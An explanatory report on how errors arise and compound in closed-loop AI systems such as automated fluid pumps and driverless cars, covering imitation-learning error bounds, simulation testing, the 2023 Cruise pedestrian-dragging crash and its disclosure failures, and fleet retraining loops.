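# Error and accountability in closed-loop AI systems that act without human validation of each decision

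## What is a closed-loop AI system, and what changes when no human validates each decision?

A closed-loop AI system carries out its own decisions and uses the results as its next inputs. The most familiar example is the driverless taxi. Many times a second, its software senses where the car is, decides what to do, and steers or brakes, and nobody approves these decisions before the car acts on them. Some insulin pumps and many trading programs work the same way. An advisory system, such as a program that marks a shadow on an X-ray for a radiologist, produces a recommendation instead, and nothing happens until a person acts on it.

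The term "closed-loop" comes from control theory, where it has a wider meaning. The online essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* gives the standard definition, in which a system is open-loop if its inputs do not depend on its outputs and closed-loop if its outputs come back as inputs. According to the essay, no physical system is perfectly open, and a system can look open at one level of description and closed at another. By this definition, a nurse who follows every recommendation on a screen and types in the results also closes a loop, which runs through the nurse. A narrower sense, in which the system itself performs the action, is more useful for questions of error and accountability.

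### One pump, three designs

Patients who have lost blood or suffered severe burns need fluid through a vein, and the right rate keeps changing. Avital, Snider and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, reviewed ten systems that calculate it. The usual cycle starts with a sensor that measures something, such as blood pressure. A controller compares the measurement with a target and works out a new infusion rate, an actuator (usually a pump) delivers the fluid, and the sensor measures again. Engineers have built this cycle in three designs:

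- **Decision support.** The machine has no direct link to the sensor, to the pump, or to either. Burn Navigator, a product for the first day or two after a major burn, takes the patient's urine output over the last three hours, predicts the next hour's, and recommends a rate that should keep it between 30 and 50 millilitres an hour. A clinician decides whether to set the pump accordingly.
- **Provider-in-loop.** Sensor, controller and pump form a complete circuit, but the controller waits for a clinician's approval before it acts.
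- **Full automation.** The approval step is gone and the controller runs the pump.

The calculation can be almost identical in all three designs. Avital and colleagues note that a developer can turn the first into the third by connecting a sensor and a pump, and the second into the third by removing the request for approval. A closed-loop system can also become an advisory one. Researchers built the system now sold as Acumen AFM to run fluid therapy during surgery with no approval step, but Edwards Lifesciences bought it in 2014 and markets it as decision support. At the time of the review, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved two of the ten systems, Acumen AFM and Burn Navigator, both of which only advise.

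Full automation has moved slowly since then. *In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller* (Snider, Vega and colleagues, 2024) reports on a controller that managed blood pressure in bleeding pigs. A January 2026 review, *Fluid therapy in adults having non-cardiac surgery*, still describes automated fluid administration as a future development.

"Full" also needs a qualification. None of the ten systems chose its own target, and Avital and colleagues expect the operating room to be the first place where such controllers can run safely, because an anaesthetist is there watching. The anaesthetist can interrupt an action, but the system does not need approval before it acts.

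### The control loop and the learning loop

The control loop is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The learning loop is a second, much slower cycle in which developers retrain the software on records of past operation and release a new version.

A system can have a control loop without a learning loop, and vice versa. RenalGuard is the simplest machine in the review, and its only rule is to infuse fluid as fast as the patient passes urine. It has a control loop but no learning loop, so its rule stays the same however many patients it treats. An advisory tool has a learning loop but no control loop if its maker refits its formulas every year on the latest patient records.

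Acumen AFM adjusts its predictions to how a patient has responded to earlier doses, so the same readings can lead to different advice. This can look like learning, but the software itself does not change. Driverless fleets have both loops. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, retrains its software on records of its cars' driving.

What people can realistically check depends on the loop's speed. Nobody can approve steering commands as fast as a car issues them, but a new software version can wait for weeks of tests. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, raises a harder case, in which code could rewrite itself in use until the car no longer runs the software a regulator certified. The two loops would then merge. If cars learn only through software releases, each version stays fixed long enough to test, though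 a certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next.

### Level 2, Level 4 and the distant helper

The Forum divides driving into perceiving the surroundings, planning a movement and controlling the vehicle. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the engineering standard that most regulators borrow from. It sorts vehicles into six levels by how the human and the system divide this work, and two of those levels matter most here.

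At Level 2, "partial driving automation", the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver watches the road throughout and remains responsible. At Level 3, an automated driving system (ADS) drives, but a human must respond when it signals for help. At Level 4, "high driving automation", the ADS performs the whole driving task and must bring the car to a safe stop if something fails, without a driver having to take over.

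The levels describe the roles that designers intended. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops paying attention still has the role of driver. So a Level 2 car is still Level 2 when its driver falls asleep, even though nobody is checking its decisions, as in a Level 4 car.

Systems that only inform or warn fall outside the levels. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, give the example of software that reads traffic signs and shows them on the windscreen. If it misreads a sign, the driver sees a wrong number. Ullrich and colleagues argue that once AI controls the car, either it must make no errors or a monitoring component must catch them and intervene. Only the second looks attainable, given that the International Transport Forum considers it impossible to exclude every risk in advance.

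Pumps and cars fit on a single scale, graded by what a person does about each action.

| Grade | What the person does | Fluid administration | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human support | Takes or ignores the advice | Burn Navigator | Speed limit shown on the windscreen |
| In the loop | Approves each action first | Provider-in-loop controller | Lane change that waits for the driver's consent |
| On the loop | Watches and can interrupt | Automated pump, anaesthetist present | Level 2 |
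| Out of the loop | Neither approves nor watches each action | Automated pump, no clinician present | Level 4 |

A Level 4 car can drive itself only within certain operating conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. *Express Terms* (2026), the rule text from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, lists geographic area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day as possible conditions.

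People also assist these driverless cars remotely, giving them information or advice without driving them. California's rules distinguish this remote assistance from remote driving, in which a person steers or brakes in real time.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes how an empty Waymo car used remote assistance in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms, then sent a prompt to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, which Texas law forbids.

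This reverses the advisory arrangement, since the person advises and the machine acts. The human agent answered a question about the scene only because the software had sent one, and did not approve the manoeuvre.

### Three things a person can validate

Driverless cars are commonly described as having no human in the loop, in the sense that no human validates each decision, but people can still validate other things.

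The smallest unit a human can validate is a *single decision*. A clinician who approves one change of infusion rate is doing per-decision validation.

A *release* is a version of the software that goes out to the whole fleet. The person reviewing it judges a policy for making millions of decisions and has to infer from tests how it will behave on the road. California asks manufacturers for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company with ordinary-sized cars must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the safety case as a document that manufacturers must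 refine throughout the system's life.

Finally, a person can validate the *operating conditions* by deciding where and when a given version may drive. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and that a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break. The DMV imposed the ban by adding a restriction to Waymo's permit, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

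That power is new. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When cars from Cruise, a rival of Waymo, kept blocking streets and emergency crews in 2023, officials had to negotiate with the company to halve its fleet voluntarily.

Driverless cars therefore lack only per-decision validation. They still have the other two kinds, but these are coarse. The freeway order, for example, came after the incidents and stopped all freeway trips to prevent a few bad ones.

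### Error and accountability

In control engineering, "error" means the gap between the measured value and the target, which the controller continually works to reduce. A pump can bring that gap to zero and still harm the patient if the sensor misreads or the clinician chose the wrong target. When we ask who must answer for a mistake, "error" has to mean a departure from the law, the design or what a competent driver would do.

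The Austin car broke the law, whereas a Pony.ai test car that crashed in California in October 2021 departed from its design. According to the California Assembly, a diagnostic function in the car could mistake a harmless rounding discrepancy for a wrong location; the driving system shut itself off, and within 2.5 seconds the car had hit a street sign. In other cases, the standard is what a competent driver would do. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Stopping may have been the cautious choice for any one car, but a competent driver would have driven through the dark junctions in turn.

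Under this definition, an action can be an error even if it causes no crash, as in Austin, where nobody was hit. It is still an error if others do the same, as the five other vehicles that passed that school bus did.

Accountability has four parts:

- explaining what happened
- repairing the cause
- compensating the people harmed
- bearing blame or punishment

When a human drives, most of the responsibility and liability for the driving falls on that one insured person. The International Transport Forum points out that this is why drivers' responsibilities and liabilities match, and that the occupants of a driverless car will not be responsible for how it drives.

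Several recent papers argue that accountability suffers when no human makes the decision. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, says that accountability usually rests with whoever decides. A clinician who reviews and endorses an output remains accountable for it, but accountability becomes unclear when no one does so. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) places the problem after a failure, because the response happens around the system and outside the process that chose the action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software that AI both writes and tests, adds that accountability also affects choices before they are made, since people take more care over a choice they expect to have to justify.

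These arguments seem strongest for blame and for care taken in advance, and weaker for the other parts. After the Pony.ai crash, there was no driver to question, but federal investigators still found the explanation, the company repaired the code, and the DMV took away its permit.

California police can now give a manufacturer a notice when its autonomous car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The California Assembly found that the notice carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver's ticket brings a fine and, after enough violations, a suspended licence. In *Whose Risks Count?*, a study of what companies disclose about AI risks, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) note that accountability depends on whether those who receive a disclosure can impose consequences. By that test, the notice alone does little to hold the manufacturer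 accountable.

If a controller in an advisory system calculates an infusion rate twice as high as it should be, the error harms nobody unless a clinician accepts the rate. The clinician has a chance to catch the mistake, and becomes partly responsible for it by accepting it. In a closed-loop system, the same error takes effect at once. Avital and colleagues observe that frequent measurement limits the damage from a bad calculation, because a new one quickly replaces it. This protection works only if the next measurement exposes the mistake. If the fault lies in the sensor, or in how the software interprets the reading, the next calculation will repeat it.

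## How does one wrong decision lead to the next when a system acts on its own outputs?

A new measurement helps only if the system responds sensibly to it. A system trained on examples may not, because its earlier mistake can put it in a situation that the examples hardly cover.

Many driving models learn by imitation. Engineers record human drivers and train a model to choose the same steering and speed as the human at each recorded moment. Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car half a metre off centre and pointing at the kerb. When the model steers slightly wrong, it puts the car in that kind of position. It has had little training there, so it is more likely to make another mistake. That mistake takes the car further from anything in the recordings, a process researchers call compounding error.

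If the system only gave advice, a driver who ignored its first wrong recommendation would keep the car in its lane, and the next recommendation would start from a familiar position.

### How fast errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a ceiling on the damage. Take a drive of T steps, each of which costs something between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as possible). A policy, meaning a rule that picks an action for each situation, copies an expert. In the situations that the expert meets, the policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε per step. The bound then follows in plain steps:

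1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done. It is therefore still in situations that the expert meets, and ε still applies.
2. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most T × ε.
3. After a mistake, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, and ε gives no information about how it will do there. At worst every step costs 1, which makes T for the whole drive.
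4. The expected extra cost is at most the chance of a mistake times its worst price: Tε × T = T²ε.

Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step (ε = 0.001) and runs for 100 steps (T = 100), which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second. It has at most a 10% chance of going wrong, and going wrong adds at most 100 to the total cost, so the expected extra cost is at most 10 (T²ε). If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, that limit would be 0.1 (Tε). Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises the Tε limit to 0.2 and the T²ε limit to 40.

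This upper bound describes the worst case, in which mistakes cluster at the start of the drive and the policy never recovers. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the bound in the example is about 5. Recovery is also often possible, as when a car drifts on a straight road. Still, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites problems in which the extra cost does grow with T².

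### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert drives first, and the engineers train a policy on the recording. Then the policy drives, and the expert labels every situation it reached with the right action. The engineers add these labels to the original data, train a new policy on the combined data, and repeat. The training data gradually includes more of the situations that the policy's own errors produce. The expert is doing something close to per-decision validation, but the labels come after the policy has acted and affect only later training.

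After enough rounds, the extra cost is now guaranteed to be at most about u × T × ε, plus a constant. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches. If an expert could undo any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows linearly with T. With u = 3, the u × T × ε term in the example above is 0.3.

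DAgger does not help much when the expert could not recover from the mistake either. If a wrong action sends the car off a bridge, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to T²ε. DAgger also fails if the model is too simple to copy the expert in the new situations, because ε then stays high however many labels the expert supplies. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), a paper on predicting the movements of road users, notes in its review of earlier work that the need for manual labels limits how far the method scales. The method also requires letting an unfinished policy make mistakes, which is a good reason to use a simulator.

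### Later results, better and worse

A system trained to copy an expert can avoid error that grows with the square of T. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) trains the copy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. The older analysis counts how often the copy's action differs from the expert's. With the logarithmic loss, for a given number of recorded drives, the copy's extra error grows only in proportion to T, and if the total error of a drive has a fixed ceiling, it does not grow with T at all. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between copy and expert did not widen as the task got longer.

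The result holds only if the model can, in principle, represent the expert's behaviour exactly and uses the same rule at every step, and if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Human drivers vary a good deal. For experts whose choices vary, Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable without a further condition similar to DAgger's requirement that mistakes be recoverable.

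In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors from copying can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions, such as a steering angle, can take any value in a range. A copy can hardly ever match such an action exactly, so guarantees that rely on exact matches do not apply. Errors can grow this way even in a stable system, where the effect of a nudge dies away by itself. An error that grows by 5% a step, for example, is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

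The proof uses two possible worlds, and the expert's recordings are not enough to determine which one the copy is in. Each world needs its own corrections, and corrections that stabilize one can destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing beat every learned policy in the long run.

This result covers smooth, predictable policies that learn from recordings alone. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less if the policy committed to four or eight actions at a time (action chunking). They also proved that plain copying works if the expert's recordings are varied enough to show what happens off the ideal path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines both remedies. But if the system is unstable to begin with,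 errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns only from recordings.

A driving model steers continuously, learns from human drivers who differ from one another, and has to handle roads that vary in how easily a car can recover from an error. None of these theorems gives the rate at which a particular model's errors grow, so developers have to measure it.

### Why replayed traffic hides these errors

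Replaying recorded traffic is an easy way to test a driving model. The model receives a recorded moment, proposes a path for the next few seconds and is scored on it. The next recorded moment shows the road from the human expert's position, whatever path the model proposed. The test therefore measures the bound's ε, but not what follows from a mistake. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that replay scores should count only as supporting evidence, because they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover.

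In a replay, other road users also repeat their recorded movements, whatever the model does. If the model brakes where the human kept going, the recorded car behind doesn't react, and the test can count a crash that a real driver would have avoided. If the model cuts in front of another driver, the recording can't show whether that driver would have braked. A useful simulator has to redraw the scene from wherever the model has steered the car and make other road users respond to it. Researchers call this closed-loop testing, while replay is called open-loop testing.

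*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores for the same models on replay and reactive tests. In the reactive test, Bench2Drive, a model drives 220 short routes among simulated road users that respond to it. The oldest replay measure, the distance between the model's path and the human's, was nearly useless for predicting driving scores on Bench2Drive. Of seven models, the one that stayed closest to the human path had the second-worst driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the seven pairs it prints give about −0.14; neither differs reliably from zero.

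A newer replay benchmark, NAVSIM, did much better. It scores a four-second plan for progress, collisions and leaving the road, and its ranking of eight models had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from Bench2Drive, which is reactive. Eight models is a small sample, and some ranked differently on the two benchmarks. SafeDrive, a very cautious model, came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises cars that drive too slowly or run out of time.

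Even a replay test that ranks models correctly can make all of them look much better than they are. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 269 ordinary turns at junctions from three photorealistic simulators. On the replay test NAVSIM, four leading models planned 86–95% of turns successfully. When the same models had to drive the turns themselves, they passed 9–68%, depending on the model and simulator, even though the closed-loop pass rule was more lenient. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100%.

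Most often the car failed by leaving the road or hitting something fixed beside it. Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles. One model, called garage, shows the effect on ε directly. Its plans strayed more than a set distance from the human path in 2–3% of frames when it was placed at the human driver's recorded positions inside junctions, and in 12% when it drove on from positions it had reached itself.

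Small heading errors could make the driving models fail a turn. Gao and colleagues took turns that three models normally passed and rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction. The models then failed roughly a fifth to a third of these turns, but only when the car was rotated to one side, which differed between models. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. Gao and colleagues also took 71 failed turns and corrected each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than 2°. This rescued 36 of the turns, while corrections of the same size in a random direction rescued 3. Most of the models steered out of such errors on straight roads but corrected too little in a junction.

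DAgger helped the team improve openpilot, an open-source model built to keep a car in its lane. The original model passed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Training on recorded human driving raised this to 51%, and a further stage that included DAgger raised it to 76%. The simulator automatically supplied the labels, in the form of a path back to the human driver's line, so nobody had to label the data by hand. Pass rates also rose in the two simulators that the team had not used for training, from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%.

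More surprisingly, deliberately pushing the car off course and teaching it the way back did not make the model any better at turns it drove by itself. It did recover from 23 of 27 pushes, against 14 for a model that had trained equally long without them. The mistakes a policy makes naturally seem to be the ones worth training on. This was one model in simulation, and none of the models in the study is a robotaxi company's own software, so the pass rates are weak evidence about commercial fleets. They do show that compounding error remains a practical problem in 2026.

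### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Errors can also compound in a system that does not imitate anyone. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that perception faults, such as suddenly losing sight of an object, can make a car's control loop unstable. In the crash that ended Cruise's driverless service in California, the car lost track of a pedestrian, misjudged how it had hit her, and chose its next action on that basis.

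Cruise (2024) filed the results of two investigations with the California Public Utilities Commission. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials, and the engineering firm Exponent examined what the car had done. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timings from both investigations into one sequence. At about 9.29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

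| Seconds | On the road | In the software |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead, against the signal | Predicts that she will clear the car's lane; the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Her path and the Nissan's now point to a collision | Does not consider a collision between two other road users |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Tracks her only intermittently from about a second later |
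| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | Detects an occupied space and sends a braking command at −0.25 |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.8 | The car stops, then moves off again within a tenth of a second | Begins a pull-over manoeuvre |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins as her body resists the movement | Registers a loss of traction |
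| 5.8 | The car is still dragging her | Detects a mismatch between the wheels and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on | |

The decisive error was misidentifying the type of collision. The software used the last known positions of nearby objects to work out where an impact had occurred. Just before impact, the car's lidar (its laser sensors) detected almost nothing of the pedestrian except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

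A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software prescribed a stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic, which would have been sensible after a light knock. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and the car kept moving. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The car carried out the manoeuvre largely as its designers intended, but based on a wrong estimate of where the pedestrian was.

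The car received new measurements throughout. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest, and the software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because the software treated the odd behaviour of its wheels as a malfunction. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

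Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over, and they were too late to prevent any of this. Koopman argues that a car that has just hit something should wait briefly for a person to assess the scene, and suggests that criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking streets may have discouraged the designers from making them wait.

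The experts disagree more about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent says in its summary that the car may have been unable to, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. Koopman, citing a calculation elsewhere in Exponent's report, says that braking the moment the pedestrian entered the lane would have prevented contact. At 18.4 mph, a car braking hard on a dry road needs about 14 feet to stop, which would have left roughly a quarter of a second to react. There is no similar dispute about the dragging. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

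### What Cruise disclosed, and what it paid

At 3.45 the next morning, a Cruise manager posted in the company's crisis channel that the car had moved forward with the pedestrian underneath it. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew this before the company briefed officials later that day. Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video of the whole crash and let them ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging. City transport, police and fire officials saw the full video and discussed it with the company. Journalists saw only a clip that ended around the moment of impact.

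Quinn Emanuel attributes much of this to a fixation on correcting early news reports, which had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. The correction was accurate but incomplete, and executives stuck to it even after they knew about the dragging.

Companies must report such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports also omitted the dragging, although employees say that NHTSA had received the full video within hours of their first meeting. On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise included the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 2 November and recalled 950 vehicles. Cruise says in a public statement that it updated the software to fix the underlying problems. Its chief executive resigned,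 and it later cut 24% of its workforce.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had set out to mislead regulators. That conclusion deserves some caution. As Smith (2024) pointed out, the firm's clients were Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors. The firm also had not interviewed the regulators.

NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on Cruise, Chapman (2024) reported on 30 September in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*. The settlement ran for two years, with an option for a third, and required quarterly meetings with the regulator and a plan for better crash reporting, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. In November, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back a charge while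 the company meets agreed terms (Claims Journal, 2024).

The criminal case is somewhat at odds with Quinn Emanuel's finding, although the U.S. Department of Justice based its charge on a written record, and Cruise says the law firm's finding was about the spoken briefings. Both fines were for how the company had reported the crash, while the faulty collision response led to a recall and a software update.

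## How does a driverless fleet learn from its own driving, and how can that go wrong?

Cruise changed its software after a crash exposed a fault, whereas Waymo has automated much of the search for faults. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, and the company uses records of this driving to find poor driving, retrain its models and release a new version.

### Waymo's two training loops

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three models. The Driver plans the car's path, the Simulator generates artificial traffic, and the Critic reviews driving and flags poor behaviour. Waymo develops all three from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. For each, it first trains a large "teacher", which is too slow to run in a car or over hundreds of millions of simulated miles. It then trains a smaller "student" to imitate the teacher, and the cars run the student.

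The inner loop takes place entirely in simulation, where the Driver can make any number of mistakes without hurting anyone. It drives in simulated traffic, receives a reward or penalty for what it does, and adjusts to earn more reward. This method is called reinforcement learning.

The outer loop starts on real roads:

1. The Critic searches the records of driverless trips for poor driving. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, feedback from riders and local communities also points engineers to problems.
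2. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did.
3. It retrains the Driver on those alternatives.
4. The retrained Driver drives in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the fault has gone.
5. A safety review decides whether to release the new version.

The first three steps resemble DAgger because the training data come from situations the car itself gets into, so the outer loop should reduce compounding error. But DAgger gets its labels from a reliable expert, whereas here software both picks out the mistakes and generates the better driving, so the new Driver can only be as good as those selections and corrections.

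At the last step, people decide whether to release the new version. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's procedure, which uses twelve criteria, including the predicted collision rate, compliance with traffic law, and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. The person responsible for each method writes a report on the candidate version, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can also limit where the version drives, how many miles it covers and how quickly it spreads through the fleet. The paper doesn't give the thresholds for passing, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the procedure is.

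### Other companies, and what "continual learning" means

Less is public about Waymo's competitors. Zoox, the robotaxi company owned by Amazon, sums up its safety case in one number, the predicted miles per collision, injury or death. It checks this number against a target before releasing any safety-relevant software, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings, three weeks after recalling every robotaxi* (2026). Its cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so a safety driver could not take over during tests. Zoox has relied more on simulation and analysis than on mileage, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026).

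Tesla, Wayve and Waabi use "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. The investment site Longport reported in October 2025 that Tesla also has a simulator made entirely of neural networks, which can test the driving model in scenes that respond to how it drives.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises that Zoox can "continuously retrain" its models, but that work happens in data centres. None of these companies describes a car that changes its own model on the road, so "continual learning" in this industry means frequent releases. Waymo conducts its reviews at discrete points in time and approves a fixed combination of hardware and software in each one.

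Between releases, a car does not learn from its mistakes. If it misjudges an odd vehicle in the morning, it will probably misjudge the same vehicle in the afternoon. Each release goes through tests first, but those tests can miss the problems described below.

### The records contain only one outcome

Suppose a car waits at a junction for a cyclist, who then turns off the other way. The record shows that the car waited and nothing bad happened, but not whether the car could have gone safely. If the Driver waits every time, ten thousand such records contain no more information than one about what would happen if it went.

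Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers, some of whom would have gone ahead where others would have waited. Its driverless cars have now covered far more miles than those recordings did. The fleet's records contain many more situations, but probably less variety in how the car responds to each.

Overly risky driving is also easier to find in the records than overly cautious driving, because going when the car should have waited may cause a near miss that the Critic can find, while waiting needlessly causes only a delay.

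Waymo (2026) introduced the "World Model", a simulator that lets engineers replay a recorded scene with a different action, for example to see whether the car could have safely gone ahead instead of yielding. Older methods reconstruct the scene from the recording, and the images break down if the simulated car strays too far from the original route. The World Model generates the missing views.

Even when a simulated junction looks realistic, the cyclist's behaviour is still a guess. A Zoox engineer told The Robot Report that simulation is always an approximation, and that its gap from reality can affect both training and validation in unexpected ways. If simulated cyclists give way slightly more readily than real ones, going will look safe in the Simulator. The Driver will learn to go, and it will pass the tests because they use the same simulated cyclists.

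The first independent check comes after release. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo adds extra monitoring while a new version spreads through the fleet, to see whether its performance matches the predictions used to approve it. A gradual rollout is therefore partly a cautious experiment on public roads.

### Retraining changes the data

Each software release changes how the cars drive, which changes the situations they meet and how other people respond to the cars. The next version then learns from the resulting data.

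Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied loops of this kind. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that thinks a borrower is risky, for example, charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response is to retrain: fit a model to the current data, deploy it, collect new data and fit again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles at a stable point, where retraining returns the same model, if

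εβ/γ < 1.

The three symbols describe the data and the loss, which is the measure of error that training tries to minimise:

- **ε (sensitivity)** is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- **β (smoothness)** is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change by one unit.
- **γ (strong convexity)** is the least curvature that the loss has anywhere. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply as the model moves away from its best setting.

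A shift in the data moves the best setting. The product εβ limits how much the shift changes the slope of the loss, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, which limits how far the setting moves. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks every time if this ratio is below 1.

In an invented example, a model predicts how many seconds a human driver will hesitate at a four-way stop, and the car waits that long. Human drivers hesitate for 2 seconds with one another. A waiting car makes them unsure, so they hesitate ε seconds longer for every second the model predicts. The average hesitation is therefore 2 + ε × prediction, and each retraining sets the prediction to the latest average. With the usual squared-error loss, β and γ are equal, so only ε matters.

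| Version | Prediction if ε = 0.5 | Prediction if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (trained on human traffic) | 2 s | 2 s |
| 2 | 3 s | 5 s |
| 3 | 3.5 s | 9.5 s |
| 4 | 3.75 s | 16.25 s |
| In the long run | 4 s | Grows without limit |

With ε = 0.5, each change is half the size of the previous one, and the prediction settles at 4 seconds. With ε = 1.5, each change is 1.5 times the size of the previous one, so the prediction keeps rising. Real drivers would lose patience long before the fourth version, but nothing in the retraining itself limits the prediction.

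Other losses require a smaller ε for the guarantee to hold. If a loss curves ten times as sharply in one direction as in another, for example, β/γ is at least 10, so ε must be below 0.1.

Some loops have no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining alternates forever between two answers. A fleet might do this if its cars took a side street whenever the model predicted it would be clear. The cars would jam the street, so the next model would predict a jam and the cars would avoid it. The street would then clear, the model after that would predict a clear street, and the cars would return.

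#### Why a stable point may be a bad one

In the converging example, the stable prediction is accurate, since drivers do hesitate for 4 seconds. But they would hesitate for about 2 seconds if the driverless cars went promptly. Retraining won't reveal this, because the prediction matches the records perfectly.

A stable model may not be the most accurate one available. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a weighted coin whose bias depends partly on a known feature, with strength μ, and partly on the forecast itself, with strength ε. Retraining settles at a parameter of μ/(1 − ε), but the average error is smallest at μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, retraining settles at 0.25, while the most accurate parameter is 0.33. The higher parameter gives a smaller error because it biases the coin further toward one side, which makes the outcome easier to predict. The paper also proves that the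 stable and most accurate parameters are close together when ε is small compared with γ.

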